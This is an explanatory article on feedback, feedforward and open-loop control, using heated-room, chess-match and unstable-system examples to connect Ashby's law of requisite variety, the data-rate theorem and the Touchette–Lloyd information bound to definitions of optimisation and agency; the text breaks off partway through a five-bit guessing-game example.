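# Feedback correction and fixed advance behaviour in accounts of optimisation and agency

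## Feedback control, feedforward control and fixed action sequences

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as desired, for example by keeping a room at a set temperature, a car at a set speed or an aircraft on its glide path. One of its basic distinctions is between feedback control, in which a system observes the results of its actions and corrects the error, and open-loop control, in which a system carries out a series of actions fixed before it starts.

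The distinction also matters outside engineering. Since the 1940s, philosophers and cyberneticists (students of control and communication in animals and machines) have used it to explain what purpose is. More recent writers have used it to define optimisers (roughly, processes that push the world towards some target) and agents (roughly, systems that act in pursuit of goals). These accounts disagree, partly because they use phrases such as "fixed in advance" loosely. The example of a heated room is enough to make such phrases more precise.

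### One room, three heaters

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, uses a household furnace to introduce the parts of a control system. The house is the process, or controlled system. The output is the variable to be controlled, here the room temperature. The disturbance is an influence on the output that the system does not control, here the heat lost through the walls and roof, which escapes faster when the wind blows or a door is open. The furnace is the actuator, the device that can change the output. The reference value, or setpoint, is the temperature the occupants want, and the error is the difference between it and the measured temperature. The controller is whatever determines what the furnace does.

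Suppose that the controller is a timer, which lights the furnace at six each morning and shuts it off at eight. Somebody may have chosen those hours very well, after watching how the house behaves in an average January. But nothing that happens in or around the house on a particular morning has any effect on the furnace. If the night was mild the room overheats, and if a window is open the room stays cold. This is open-loop control: acting by a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever happens meanwhile. (The timer does run off a clock, but the hour carries no information about whether this particular morning is a cold one.)

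*Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control*, another engineering textbook, describes a different heater. It proposes removing a home thermostat because it clashes with the wallpaper and people keep putting lamps next to it. Changes in the outdoor temperature cause most of the variation in how much heat the room needs, so the new system has a sensor outdoors. It also replaces the on/off fuel valve with one that can open to any position between 0 and 100 percent. The right valve position for each outdoor temperature is worked out from the insulation of the house.

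Suppose, with invented numbers, that the house loses 200 watts for every degree Celsius between inside and outside, and the furnace gives 10,000 watts at full power. To hold 20°C when it is 0°C outside, the furnace must supply 200 × 20 = 4,000 watts, so the valve opens to 40 percent. At −10°C it opens to 60 percent. The action now depends on an observation, but the sensor measures the cause of the error, not the error itself. This is feedforward control, which chooses actions from a measurement of the starting state or of a disturbance, without observing the result. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on chemical process control, points out that this needs at least a crude model of the process. In the example, the model is the figure of 200 watts per degree. If the insulation is damp and the true figure is higher, the room will be too cold, and no part of the heater will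 detect it.

Feedback control means choosing actions from the observed difference between the result so far and the target, as a thermostat does. In the textbook example from Franklin and his co-authors, it is 50°F outside, and the setpoint is 55°F overnight and rises to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace then runs until the room is slightly warmer than the setpoint, turns off, and lights again when the room has cooled to slightly below it. This cycle repeats all day. The action depends on the error and not on its cause, so a frost, an open door and a half-blocked burner all get the same response if they leave the room equally cold.

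In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) made the same distinction for living things, separating reactions to a threat from reactions to the harm itself. A mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches acts before it is hurt. The thermostat in a laboratory water bath cannot react to someone approaching with a cold flask, because no information about the flask reaches it until the water has begun to cool. The body regulates its supply of red blood cells in the same way as the water bath. A long shortage of oxygen raises their number, whether the shortage comes from heart disease or from moving up a mountain. In Ashby's analysis, an error-controlled regulator still receives information about the disturbance, but only through the regulated system, and it can use only the information that gets through.

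Many systems combine feedback and feedforward control. In Ashby's example, either a fall in body temperature or the sight of something that will bring cold can set off shivering. Industrial plants combine the two methods deliberately. *Feedforward and Ratio Control* describes a boiler drum so small that a sudden draw of steam quickly upsets its water level. A feedforward controller measures the steam flow and adjusts the incoming water before the level changes. A feedback controller then corrects any remaining error caused by an inaccurate model, a bad measurement or an unmeasured disturbance.

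Authors use different names for these arrangements, which can easily confuse a reader who moves between them. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, a lecture at Lund University, describes both feedforward and open-loop control as making a plan and executing it. Franklin and his co-authors define open-loop control as control that makes no use of the controlled output, so the heater with the outdoor sensor is open-loop by their definition. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, count any use of information about the system's state as closed-loop, including feedforward from a measured starting state, whereas elsewhere "closed-loop" means feedback.

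### Fixed actions and fixed rules

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to run the furnace when the room is a little below the setpoint and stop it when the room is a little above. The maker fixed this policy in advance, but the thermostat's actions vary. The furnace may burn for twenty minutes on a mild morning and for most of the day in a hard frost. The heater with the outdoor sensor also has a fixed policy, its table of valve positions, and its actions vary with the weather. The timer is the only one of the three devices whose actions are themselves fixed in advance.

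Textbooks on optimal control, the theory of finding the best actions for a given model and measure of success, distinguish open-loop solutions from feedback policies by what the action depends on. *Dynamic Programming* explains that in an open-loop solution, the control signal at a given moment depends only on the system's initial state. A feedback policy has the form u(t) = μ(t, x(t)), where u(t) is the action at time t, x(t) is the state at that time, and μ is the policy. The function μ stays fixed during the run, but the action changes with x(t). Diehl's lecture, also titled *Dynamic Programming*, describes the optimal policy as giving the best action for any state at any time, including states the system may never enter.

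A policy therefore has many more entries than a sequence. If a heater acts in ten time steps and its sensor distinguishes thirty temperatures, a sequence has ten entries and a policy that can vary with time has three hundred. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to take open-loop methods seriously, since finding an action for every state can take far more computation than finding a single good trajectory, and a controller that follows a trajectory needs no sensors. The extra entries bring no benefit if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, because a sequence computed from the starting state then produces the same actions as the matching optimal policy. A record of the run would not show which one was used, though only the policy would have responded if the room had been colder.

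Describing a device as "fixed in advance" is incomplete without specifying what is fixed. A thermostat only does what its makers built it to do, but that doesn't put it in the same class as a timer. In *Feedback is central to agency*, an essay on what distinguishes agents from other devices, Alex Flint makes the related point that the thermostat's internal computation runs only from sensor to heater. The feedback loop closes outside the device, where the heater warms the air in the room and the air changes the next reading.

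### Which variable is under control

A second omission causes as much trouble. A whole system is rarely open-loop or feedback-controlled as such; particular variables in it are.

Flint imagines hardcoding every turn into a car so that it drives from one precisely known place to another. He calls this "feed-forward" control, but the car measures nothing, not even a disturbance, so it is open-loop, like the timer. Adding cruise control would put the car's speed under feedback control. In Bernhardsson's description, the controller moves the throttle, the output is the car's speed, the reference value is the speed the driver wants, and the main disturbance is the slope of the road. When the car comes to a hill, it slows, the error grows, the controller opens the throttle and the speed recovers. The car's position would still be open-loop, so if a crosswind pushed it towards the ditch, the steering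 would carry on through its hardcoded turns.

Controlling the car's speed well does not control its position. If the speedometer reads slightly high and the car travels one kilometre per hour too slowly, then after an hour it is a kilometre short of where the recorded turns assume it to be. The cruise control does not correct this, because the measured speed matches the set speed. A sensor for the slope of the road would let the throttle open before the car slows down, which adds feedforward control of speed but still leaves the position uncorrected.

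The furnace example is mixed in the same way. Feedback controls the room temperature, but the setpoint follows an open-loop schedule and rises from 55 to 65°F at six o'clock, whether or not anyone is at home. Franklin and his co-authors mention newer thermostats with motion detectors that learn the schedule from when people come and go, so in those the schedule also responds to observation.

Feedback also acts on the variable the sensor measures, which may not be the one people care about. A thermostat near a fireplace keeps the living room at 68°F while the study is freezing. The same textbook repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap, which corrected the reading but did not cool the batch, which was about to explode.

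### Replanning

The same chapter also compares simple feedback to driving in fog so thick that the driver can see only the road right in front of the car. In clear weather, drivers look ahead and plan, but they also keep looking while they carry out the plan, so their behaviour is hard to classify as either a fixed sequence or feedback.

The engineering version is receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. For example, a heating controller might work in ten-minute steps and plan six hours ahead. At 6:00 it measures the room's temperature and uses a model of the house to compute the best series of thirty-six furnace settings for the next six hours. It applies only the first setting, for ten minutes. At 6:10 it measures again. The room is two degrees colder than the model predicted because somebody has opened a window. The controller discards the thirty-five unused settings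 and computes thirty-six new ones from the new temperature. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general procedure: solve an open-loop problem over a finite stretch of time, apply the first action, move the horizon forward, measure the state, and solve again.

Each plan on its own is a fixed sequence. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the planning step as a choice of actions a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+d) that maximises the expected value of

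R(s(t), a(t)) + … + R(s(t+d), a(t+d)) + V(s(t+d+1)),

where s is the state at each step, R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and V is an estimate of how good the state at the end of the plan is for everything that comes afterwards. The expectation averages over the states that the model predicts. The planner has to pick the whole list at once, so no action in it can depend on which of those states turns up. Murphy calls the method open-loop planning for exactly this reason. The planner computes every list as though there would be no second look, although there will be one in ten minutes.

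Judged by its inputs and outputs, the same controller is a feedback policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, writes this policy as π(x) = u₀(x), meaning that the action in the present state x is the first entry of the plan that starts from x. Like the thermostat's rule, this is a fixed rule from observations to actions, but the controller computes each action when it needs it instead of reading it off a stored list. Murphy's "open-loop" is therefore right about a single plan, and the robotics text's claim that the procedure embeds feedback in open-loop optimisation is right about the series of plans.

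The longer the controller waits between temperature measurements, the more it behaves like a timer and the less like a thermostat. *Reduced Order Model Predictive Control for Parametrized Parabolic Partial Differential Equations* (2021) calls this interval the control horizon and allows it to cover several steps of the plan. With a control horizon of ten minutes, the open window cools the room for ten minutes before the controller corrects for it. With a horizon of the full six hours, the controller applies a whole morning's settings without measuring the temperature again. The plan still starts from a measured temperature, so strictly this is feedforward control at the moment of planning and open-loop control from then on.

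Flint calls a replanning car a "two-level adaptive system" because he sees one feedback loop inside the planner and another outside it. In the inner loop, a search procedure repeatedly simulates and adjusts a candidate plan until it works in the simulation. Meanwhile, in the outer loop, the car moves, other drivers react, and the planner uses new sensor readings to correct the car's position on the road. A thermostat has only the outer loop. Flint thinks the same may be true of trees, which regrow lost limbs and shift their roots towards water without, as far as anyone knows, searching through plans.

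### From control to agency

Flint suggests, based on these cases, that an agent seems to be a device that creates a feedback loop between itself and the world, so that the two together move towards a target configuration from a wide variety of starting environments. If so, a tree has a fair claim to agency, but the car with the hardcoded turns has none, however carefully its route was planned.

Correcting errors may not make a system an optimiser or an agent, and a system that corrects nothing may still be one. A thermostat corrects errors, but many people would hesitate to call it an agent or even an optimiser. A car following a hardcoded route corrects nothing, yet its route may be the best of a million that somebody compared before it set off.

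## What fixed action sequences and feedback can and cannot achieve

A fixed action sequence loses nothing by doing without sensors if its maker can perfectly predict what will happen during the run. Otherwise, the loss depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### Where the two tie

In a deterministic problem, the current state and the action determine the next state. Bertsekas (2009), in *Lecture Slides on Dynamic Programming*, notes that open-loop control is then as good as closed-loop control, since a sequence computed from the starting state can reproduce every action the best policy would take. No sequence can beat the best policy, because a sequence is itself a policy that ignores the state.

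In one of Bertsekas's examples, a piece of material passes through two ovens, each of which moves the material's temperature part of the way towards the oven's own. If the material starts at temperature x₀ and the first oven is at u₀, the material leaves that oven at x₁ = (1 − a)x₀ + au₀, where a is between 0 and 1. The second oven, at temperature u₁, changes x₁ to x₂ in the same way. The aim is to minimise the total cost r(x₂ − T)² + u₀² + u₁², where T is the target final temperature and r sets how much missing it matters relative to the cost of heating.

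Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is one half, r is 28.8, T is 100 degrees above room temperature and the material starts at room temperature. The best settings are then 72 degrees above room temperature for the first oven and 144 for the second. The material leaves the first oven at 36 and the second at 90, stopping short of 100 because the last ten degrees would take more heating than they are worth. A feedback policy would instead measure the material's temperature, x₁, between the ovens and set the second one to about 175.6 − 0.88x₁, which also comes to 144 when x₁ is 36.

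The fixed sequence and the policy no longer perform equally well once the measurement can differ from the prediction. If the first oven runs cool and the material leaves it at 26, the fixed sequence still sets the second oven to 144, and the material finishes at 85. The policy sets the second oven to about 153, and the material finishes at just over 89.

### A chess match

Bertsekas uses a two-game chess match to show the value of such information. In each game, the player chooses between bold play, which wins with a probability below one half and otherwise loses, and timid play, which usually draws and otherwise loses. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player*, a page on a mathematical puzzle site, works through the same match with a 0.45 probability of winning for bold play and a 0.9 probability of drawing for timid play. A win scores one point and a draw half a point. If the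 players are level after two games, they go to sudden death, where the next win takes the match. Only bold play can win a game, so the player is bold in sudden death and wins it with probability 0.45.

A fixed plan names the style for both games before the match begins. Take the plan of playing boldly twice. The player wins both games with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. One win and one loss, in either order, have probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495 and lead to sudden death, which adds 0.495 × 0.45, or about 0.223. The total is about 0.425. The same sums for all four plans give:

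| Fixed plan | Wins within two games | Reaches sudden death | Wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, then bold | 0.2025 | 0.495 | 0.425 |
| Bold, then timid | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.425 |
| Timid, then bold | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.425 |
| Timid, then timid | 0 | 0.81 | 0.365 |

(The first three are exactly equal because 0.9 happens to be twice 0.45.) Tossing a coin to choose between plans does not help, since it only averages their chances.

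Now let the player see the first result before choosing how to play the second game. It is easiest to work backwards. A player who is one game up and plays timidly wins the match at once with probability 0.9, and otherwise goes to sudden death, so the chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. Bold play from the same position gives only 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.70. A player who is one game down cannot recover with a draw. Bold play has to win this game and then sudden death, with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The best policy is therefore to start boldly, then play timidly after a win and boldly after a loss. Its chance of winning the match is

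0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025 = 0.536625,

which is the figure that Cut the Knot gives. A player who cannot win more than 45 percent of games in either style is now more likely than not to win the match.

The policy and the plan "bold, then timid" do the same thing after a first-game win. After a first-game loss, which happens 55 percent of the time, the plan plays for a draw that can no longer help, while the policy still has a 0.2025 chance of winning the match. The product, 0.55 × 0.2025, is about 0.111, which accounts for the whole difference between the plan's 0.425 chance of winning the match and the policy's 0.537.

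Seeing a result has no value if it would not change what the player does next. If the player opens timidly, they will be either level or one down after the first game, and bold play is the better choice in both cases. A player who sees the first result will therefore act the same way as one who does not, and both win with probability 0.425.

### Weak heaters and draughts

The chess player knows all the probabilities but not the result. More often, an agent's model is also partly wrong. The heated room from the previous section shows how far feedback corrects such an error.

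The house needs 200 watts for each degree above the outside temperature, so when it is 0°C outside, it needs 4,000 watts to stay at 20°C. If the furnace is 20 percent weaker than assumed, a controller that relies on the model gets only 3,200 watts from it. The room then settles at 16°C, so its rise above the outside temperature is also 20 percent too small.

Replace this with a feedback controller that supplies 1,800 watts for every degree by which the room falls short of its setting. This is enough heat to warm the room by nine degrees, so each degree of error produces a correction worth nine. Engineers call this ratio the loop gain. If r is the setting and T the room temperature, the room settles where

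T = 9(r − T), which gives T = 0.9r.

With the setting at 20°C, the room would therefore reach only 18°C. The designer can allow for this with a prefilter, a step that multiplies the target temperature by 10/9 before the controller uses it. The setting becomes 22.2°C, and the room settles at exactly 20°C if the model is right.

With the weaker furnace, the loop gain falls by 20 percent to 7.2. The room settles where T = 7.2(22.2 − T), at about 19.5°C. The error is about 2.4 percent instead of 20 percent.

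Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances in the same way. A draught that removes 1,000 watts would cool the room by five degrees if the furnace did not respond. With feedback, the equation becomes T = 9(22.2 − T) − 5, and the room settles at 19.5°C, half a degree below the target. In general, a loop gain of L divides the effect of a steady disturbance by 1 + L, which is ten here.

Feedback does not correct errors in the sensor. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the controller treats the room as warmer than it is, and the room settles 0.9 degrees too cold. With feedback, the result depends much less on an accurate furnace and almost entirely on an accurate thermometer. This is usually worthwhile, because a good thermometer is cheaper than an exact model of the furnace, the house and the weather.

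### When small errors grow

In the heated room, the fixed valve setting leaves a lasting error, but the error does not grow. A house that starts the morning two degrees too warm loses the extra heat through its walls, with or without a controller. Other systems push errors outwards. A broom balanced upright on a hand falls faster the further it leans. A simple model of this is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t),

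where x is the distance from the desired position and u is the action. Left alone, the system doubles its distance at every step.

Suppose the designer plans a sequence of actions believing that the system starts at exactly zero, when it actually starts at 0.01. The planned and actual runs receive the same actions, so the actions cancel out when one run is subtracted from the other. Whatever the actions are, the gap between the runs doubles at each step and reaches 0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24 after ten steps. The feedback rule u = −2x removes the error in a single step, because 2x − 2x = 0. If a new disturbance arrives at every step, the rule removes each one a step later, so the disturbances never build up.

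Measuring the starting position more precisely only delays the point at which the gap becomes too large. To keep the gap below 1 for ten steps, the designer must know the starting position to within about a thousandth; for a hundred steps, to within about 10⁻³⁰. Each further step doubles the required precision, adding one bit to the measurement, and even this works only if nothing disturbs the system later.

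In a system that halves errors, x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t), the same starting error shrinks to about 0.00001 after ten steps under any fixed sequence. A fixed sequence can therefore work well for a long time if the system corrects deviations by itself.

A controller that observes the doubling system as it runs does not need perfect measurements, but it needs a minimum supply of them. The data-rate theorem gives the amount. In the form that Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit to Nair and Evans, a controller that receives R bits per step can stabilise a linear system if and only if

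R > Σ log₂|η|,

where the sum runs over the system's unstable eigenvalues η. These are the factors, of size 1 or more, by which the system multiplies deviations in different directions at each step. The doubling system has one such factor, 2, and log₂ 2 = 1, so it needs more than one bit per step. A system with one direction that doubles and another that quadruples needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

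The doubling system shows why. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width 1. At the next step, the interval is 2 wide. The controller's action shifts the interval but cannot narrow it, so only a message from the sensor can reduce the uncertainty. Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* defines the rate of a channel that carries one of M symbols at each step as log₂ M bits. With two symbols, or 1 bit, the sensor can report which half of the interval contains x, which brings the width back to 1 at each step. With three symbols, or about 1.58 bits, the width falls by a third at each step.

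Disturbances increase the difference between using two symbols and using three. If each step adds 0.1 to the width of the interval, the uncertainty with two symbols grows by 0.1 per step without limit, however the controller uses the messages. With three symbols, it settles at 0.3, where the one-third reduction offsets the 0.1 added at each step.

### Measurements that arrive late

Raising the loop gain from 9 to 99 would divide a disturbance by a hundred instead of ten, but too high a gain makes a controller overcorrect if it cannot adjust continuously. Suppose the controller reads the thermometer at intervals and holds the furnace steady in between, and that in each interval the room moves a tenth of the way to the temperature at which it would settle. A deviation of one degree then becomes 1 − 0.1 × (1 + L) degrees by the next reading, where L is the loop gain. With a gain of 9, this is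 zero, so the correction is complete in one interval. With a gain of 99, it is −9, so a room one degree too cold becomes nine degrees too warm, and the next correction is larger still. A real furnace cannot supply negative heat, so it would end up swinging between full power and off.

Late information does more damage in a system that is already unstable. In the doubling system, let the controller act on a measurement that is one step old, so that u(t) = −kx(t−1), where the gain k is any number the designer likes. The system becomes

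x(t+1) = 2x(t) − kx(t−1).

To find out whether errors die away, look for solutions in which x is multiplied by the same factor z at every step. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ and dividing by zᵗ⁻¹ gives

z² − 2z + k = 0, with roots z = 1 ± √(1 − k).

Errors die away only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. Because the roots always add up to 2, at least one must have size 1 or more, so no value of k works. If k is below 1, one root is greater than 1 and the error grows steadily. If k is 1, both roots equal 1 and the error still does not die away. If k is above 1, the roots are complex numbers of size √k, and the system swings from side to side by growing amounts.

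With the delay, the gain k = 2, which worked perfectly without it, makes the system swing back and forth. Starting from 0.01 with no earlier error, the values of x are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0, −0.04, −0.08, −0.08, 0 and 0.16. At the fourth value the system is exactly on target, but the controller is still responding to the previous value of 0.02 and pushes the system out on the other side. Early cyberneticists compared such oscillations with the tremor of a patient whose hand keeps overshooting the object it is reaching for.

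The remedy is to use one more piece of information that the controller already has, which is what it did last. From the old measurement and its own last action, it can predict the present state as 2x(t−1) + u(t−1). It then applies the rule u = −2x to the prediction:

u(t) = −2[2x(t−1) + u(t−1)].

Without disturbances, the prediction is exact and the error disappears as soon as the first measurement takes effect. Bertsekas handles time lags similarly, by enlarging the state to include the earlier values that still affect what happens next. The controller still follows a fixed rule, but its input is now a pair of numbers.

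Prediction only partly compensates for the delay. A disturbance that arrives after the last measurement is missing from the prediction, so the system doubles it once before the controller can respond. The controller also depends more on its model. If the system multiplies errors by a factor other than 2, the rule u = −2x without delay still stabilises it for any factor between 1 and 3, while the predicting controller, which also assumes a factor of 2, stabilises it only for factors between 1.5 and about 2.33.

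### Acting on the disturbance or on the error

A controller that learns of a disturbance through its effects is always somewhat late, even with a fast sensor. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks what such a controller can achieve at best, and compares it with one that observes the disturbance directly. He models the problem as a game in which player D, the disturbance, chooses a row of the table below and player R, the regulator, chooses a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet, and R's goal is to make it *a*.

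| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R sees D's move first, R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force b or c just as reliably. A regulator driven by the disturbance can therefore be perfect in principle.

Now suppose R responds only to the outcome, as a thermostat responds only to the temperature, so that R's move is a function of the outcome. If two different rows both led to a, R would make the same move in both. But no column contains a twice, so two rows cannot both lead to a. The same holds for b and c. Three disturbances must therefore produce three different outcomes, just as they would if R never changed its move.

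Ashby also gives a less formal argument, using the example of someone choosing between two water baths from a day's record of their temperatures. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the cold flasks and draughts it was exposed to. A perfect regulator would keep every trace of the disturbance out of the outcome. But an error-driven regulator gets its information from the outcome, so the better it regulates, the less information it gets.

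The draught in the heated room puts numbers on this. The draught takes 1,000 watts, and the room settles half a degree too cold. That half-degree makes the controller supply an extra 900 watts, and the cooler room loses 100 watts less to the outside, which together make up the 1,000. If the room returned to exactly 20°C, the controller would withdraw the extra heat and the room would cool again. Some error has to remain to keep the correction going. (Integral control, which acts on the sum of past errors, can bring a steady error to zero, but only after an error has occurred.)

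Ashby's game treats the outcome as either right or wrong, which makes error-driven regulation look worse than it usually is. Most real variables vary by degree. An animal can be slightly dehydrated long before it dies of thirst, and if it drinks while the dehydration is still mild, the regulation has succeeded, though imperfectly. In Ashby's account, simple feedback works this way, using information from small errors to prevent large ones. It comes too late when even a small error is fatal, as with a mouse and a cat's claws.

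To regulate perfectly by responding to disturbances, a regulator must detect every disturbance that matters, know what each will do, and finish responding before the effect begins. Ashby describes ways of gaining time. Nerve fibres develop sheaths that carry signals faster, and traders send word of a perishable cargo by cable so that the port is ready when the ship arrives. Regulation also suffers when the regulator lacks information, like a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, or cannot act on it, like a sailor with a stuck rudder. A wrong model causes errors too. With the weak furnace, a heater that measures only the outdoor temperature leaves the room four degrees too cold, about eight times the error of the feedback controller.

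### Requisite variety

Even a regulator that detects every disturbance in time needs enough different responses. Without the table's last column, R can play only α or β. It can still counter disturbances 1 and 2 correctly, but disturbance 3 leads to b or c. With only one column left, D alone determines the outcome.

Ashby turned this into a general result, the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that the table has r rows and c columns, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A given outcome can then occur at most once for each column, so it can cover at most c rows. Covering all r rows takes at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, the best regulator imaginable still leaves three outcomes. In logarithms, the law is

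V_O ≥ V_D − V_R,

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcome, the disturbance and the regulator's moves. Ashby's slogan for it is "variety can destroy variety".

The law is a mathematical fact about tables and, as Ashby says, does not depend on experiment. Whether it applies to a real case depends on whether the table has the required form. Often it does not, because the same response deals with several disturbances. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the lower limit on the variety of outcomes falls by a further log k. One of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and a column that gives the desired outcome for four of them. If the fifth never occurs, the regulator can make that one move every time without detecting the disturbance. A tortoise's shell works in much the same way, protecting the tissue underneath from a wide range of blows and bites while the tortoise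 does nothing.

An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* applies the law in reverse. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions every second. These channels carry about 0.6 and 5.6 bits per second. If they are normally enough for full control of the ship, then the gusts, shoals and traffic that threaten it cannot normally amount to more than about 6.3 bits per second. The data-rate theorem involves a similar comparison, but the doubling system itself generates one bit of uncertainty per step, even when nothing disturbs it.

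A regulator with many different moves gains nothing from them unless it matches them to the disturbance. A timer could run through a hundred different furnace settings in a day and regulate no better than one with a single setting. Ashby's second proof covers this. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Under a condition that corresponds to having no repeated outcomes in a column,

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H_D(R)],

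where H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcome, the disturbance and the regulator's move, and H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the move that remains once the disturbance is known. For the timer, knowing the weather says nothing about the setting, so the bracket is zero and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. For a regulator whose move depends only on the disturbance, H_D(R) is zero and every bit of variety in its moves can count. The quantity in the bracket is the mutual information between disturbance and response, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It also appears in a bound by Touchette and Lloyd, which makes separate allowance for what a controller can achieve without observing anything.

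## How much observation can improve an outcome: the Touchette–Lloyd bound

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits how much more a controller can reduce uncertainty about the final state by letting its action depend on the starting state. It applies whenever a starting state and an action together produce a final state, whether or not chance is involved. Unlike Ashby's entropy inequality, it does not require a table in which no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

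### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X, in bits, is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and five tosses have 5 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A coin that always lands heads has none.

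Learning about one variable can reduce the uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend tosses five coins and reveals the first two. Three tosses remain unknown, so the uncertainty falls from 5 bits to 3. The uncertainty that remains about X, on average, for somebody who knows A is the conditional entropy, H(X|A). To calculate it, find the entropy of X separately for each value of A, then average the results according to how often each value occurs. Mutual information is the difference,

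I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A),

which is 2 bits in the example. It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it is never negative. A particular value of A can leave an observer less sure about X than before, but on average this does not happen.

### The theorem

Let X be the state of the environment before the action, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The dynamics give the probability of each final state for every combination of starting state and action. The policy gives the probability of each action in each starting state. If those probabilities are the same in every starting state, the policy is blind and the mutual information I(X;A) is zero. Otherwise, the policy is sighted. A blind policy can always take the same action or choose one at random, independently of X.

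The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). A controller that brings a room to 20°C from anywhere between 10 and 30 has a large entropy reduction, since its final temperature is much easier to predict than its first. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite to control, though control also requires more than that. Their theorem is

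ΔH ≤ M + I(X;A),

where M, the blind maximum, is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the starting state can therefore add at most one bit to the blind maximum.

Touchette and Lloyd's original argument comes from physics. They treat the system, the controller and the surroundings as one closed whole, whose total entropy stays constant. That total is the entropy of the system plus the entropy of everything else, minus the mutual information between the two. The system's entropy can therefore fall only if the entropy of everything else rises or the mutual information falls. A blind controller shares no information with the system at the start, so only a sighted one can reduce the system's entropy in the second way.

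### Why the theorem holds

In 2004, Touchette and Lloyd gave a second proof that needs no physics. It sorts the records of many runs of a sighted policy into piles, one for each action. The runs in each pile look exactly like runs of a blind policy that always takes that action. The policy's sight affects only which starting states end up in which pile.

Take the pile for one action, a. Its starting states follow the distribution P(X|A=a), which may differ from the overall distribution of X. Since M is the most that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, it also limits the entropy reduction in this pile:

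H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ M.

The same limit holds for every pile. Averaging over the piles, with each weighted by how often the policy takes that action, gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ M.

This concerns the uncertainty of somebody who knows which action the policy took. The theorem concerns the final state itself, whoever is looking, so the piles have to go back together. Mixing them cannot reduce uncertainty, because H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore

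H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − M.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) reverses the inequality:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ M + H(X) − H(X|A).

The last two terms are the mutual information I(X;A), which completes the proof.

### A switch that uses every bit

In the simplest case where the two sides are equal, the system is a single bit, with state 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone (A = 0) or flip it (A = 1). Engineers call this operation a controlled-NOT gate.

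No blind policy can reduce the entropy here, so the blind maximum is zero. Leaving the bit alone changes nothing, and flipping it every time only swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1. Deciding by coin toss increases the entropy unless 0 and 1 were already equally likely, because uncertainty about the action becomes uncertainty about the result. Touchette and Lloyd prove that, in general, no random mixture of actions reduces entropy more than the best single action does.

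Now suppose the controller reads the bit and flips it only if it is 1. The result is always 0. If the bit was initially equally likely to be 0 or 1, the controller gathered 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

A faulty sensor lowers both the entropy reduction and the mutual information between state and action. If it misreads the bit one time in ten, the final state is wrong one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. Starting from an even chance, or 1 bit of entropy, the reduction is 0.53 bits. The mutual information is also 0.53 bits, so the controller still uses all of its information to reduce entropy.

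If the bit instead starts at 0 nine times out of ten, its entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after the controller acts, because the controller introduces errors as often as it removes them. The controller gathers about 0.21 bits of information but does no better than if it had left the bit alone.

A controller can also fail to use all the information in a thermometer reading. Suppose the room's deviation from its target follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, and the thermometer's error follows another of the same width. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the room. A controller that shifts the temperature by the full measured deviation replaces the original deviation with the thermometer's error, so the spread is still one degree. A controller that shifts it by half the measured deviation reduces the spread to about 0.71 degrees, which lowers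 the entropy by the full half bit. If P is the variance of the deviation and N that of the error, Touchette and Lloyd show that correcting by the fraction P/(P + N) of the measured deviation always uses all the information in such a reading.

### Guessing a five-bit string

A policy usually uses more information than its results reveal. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, shows this with a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, each equally likely, and the player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

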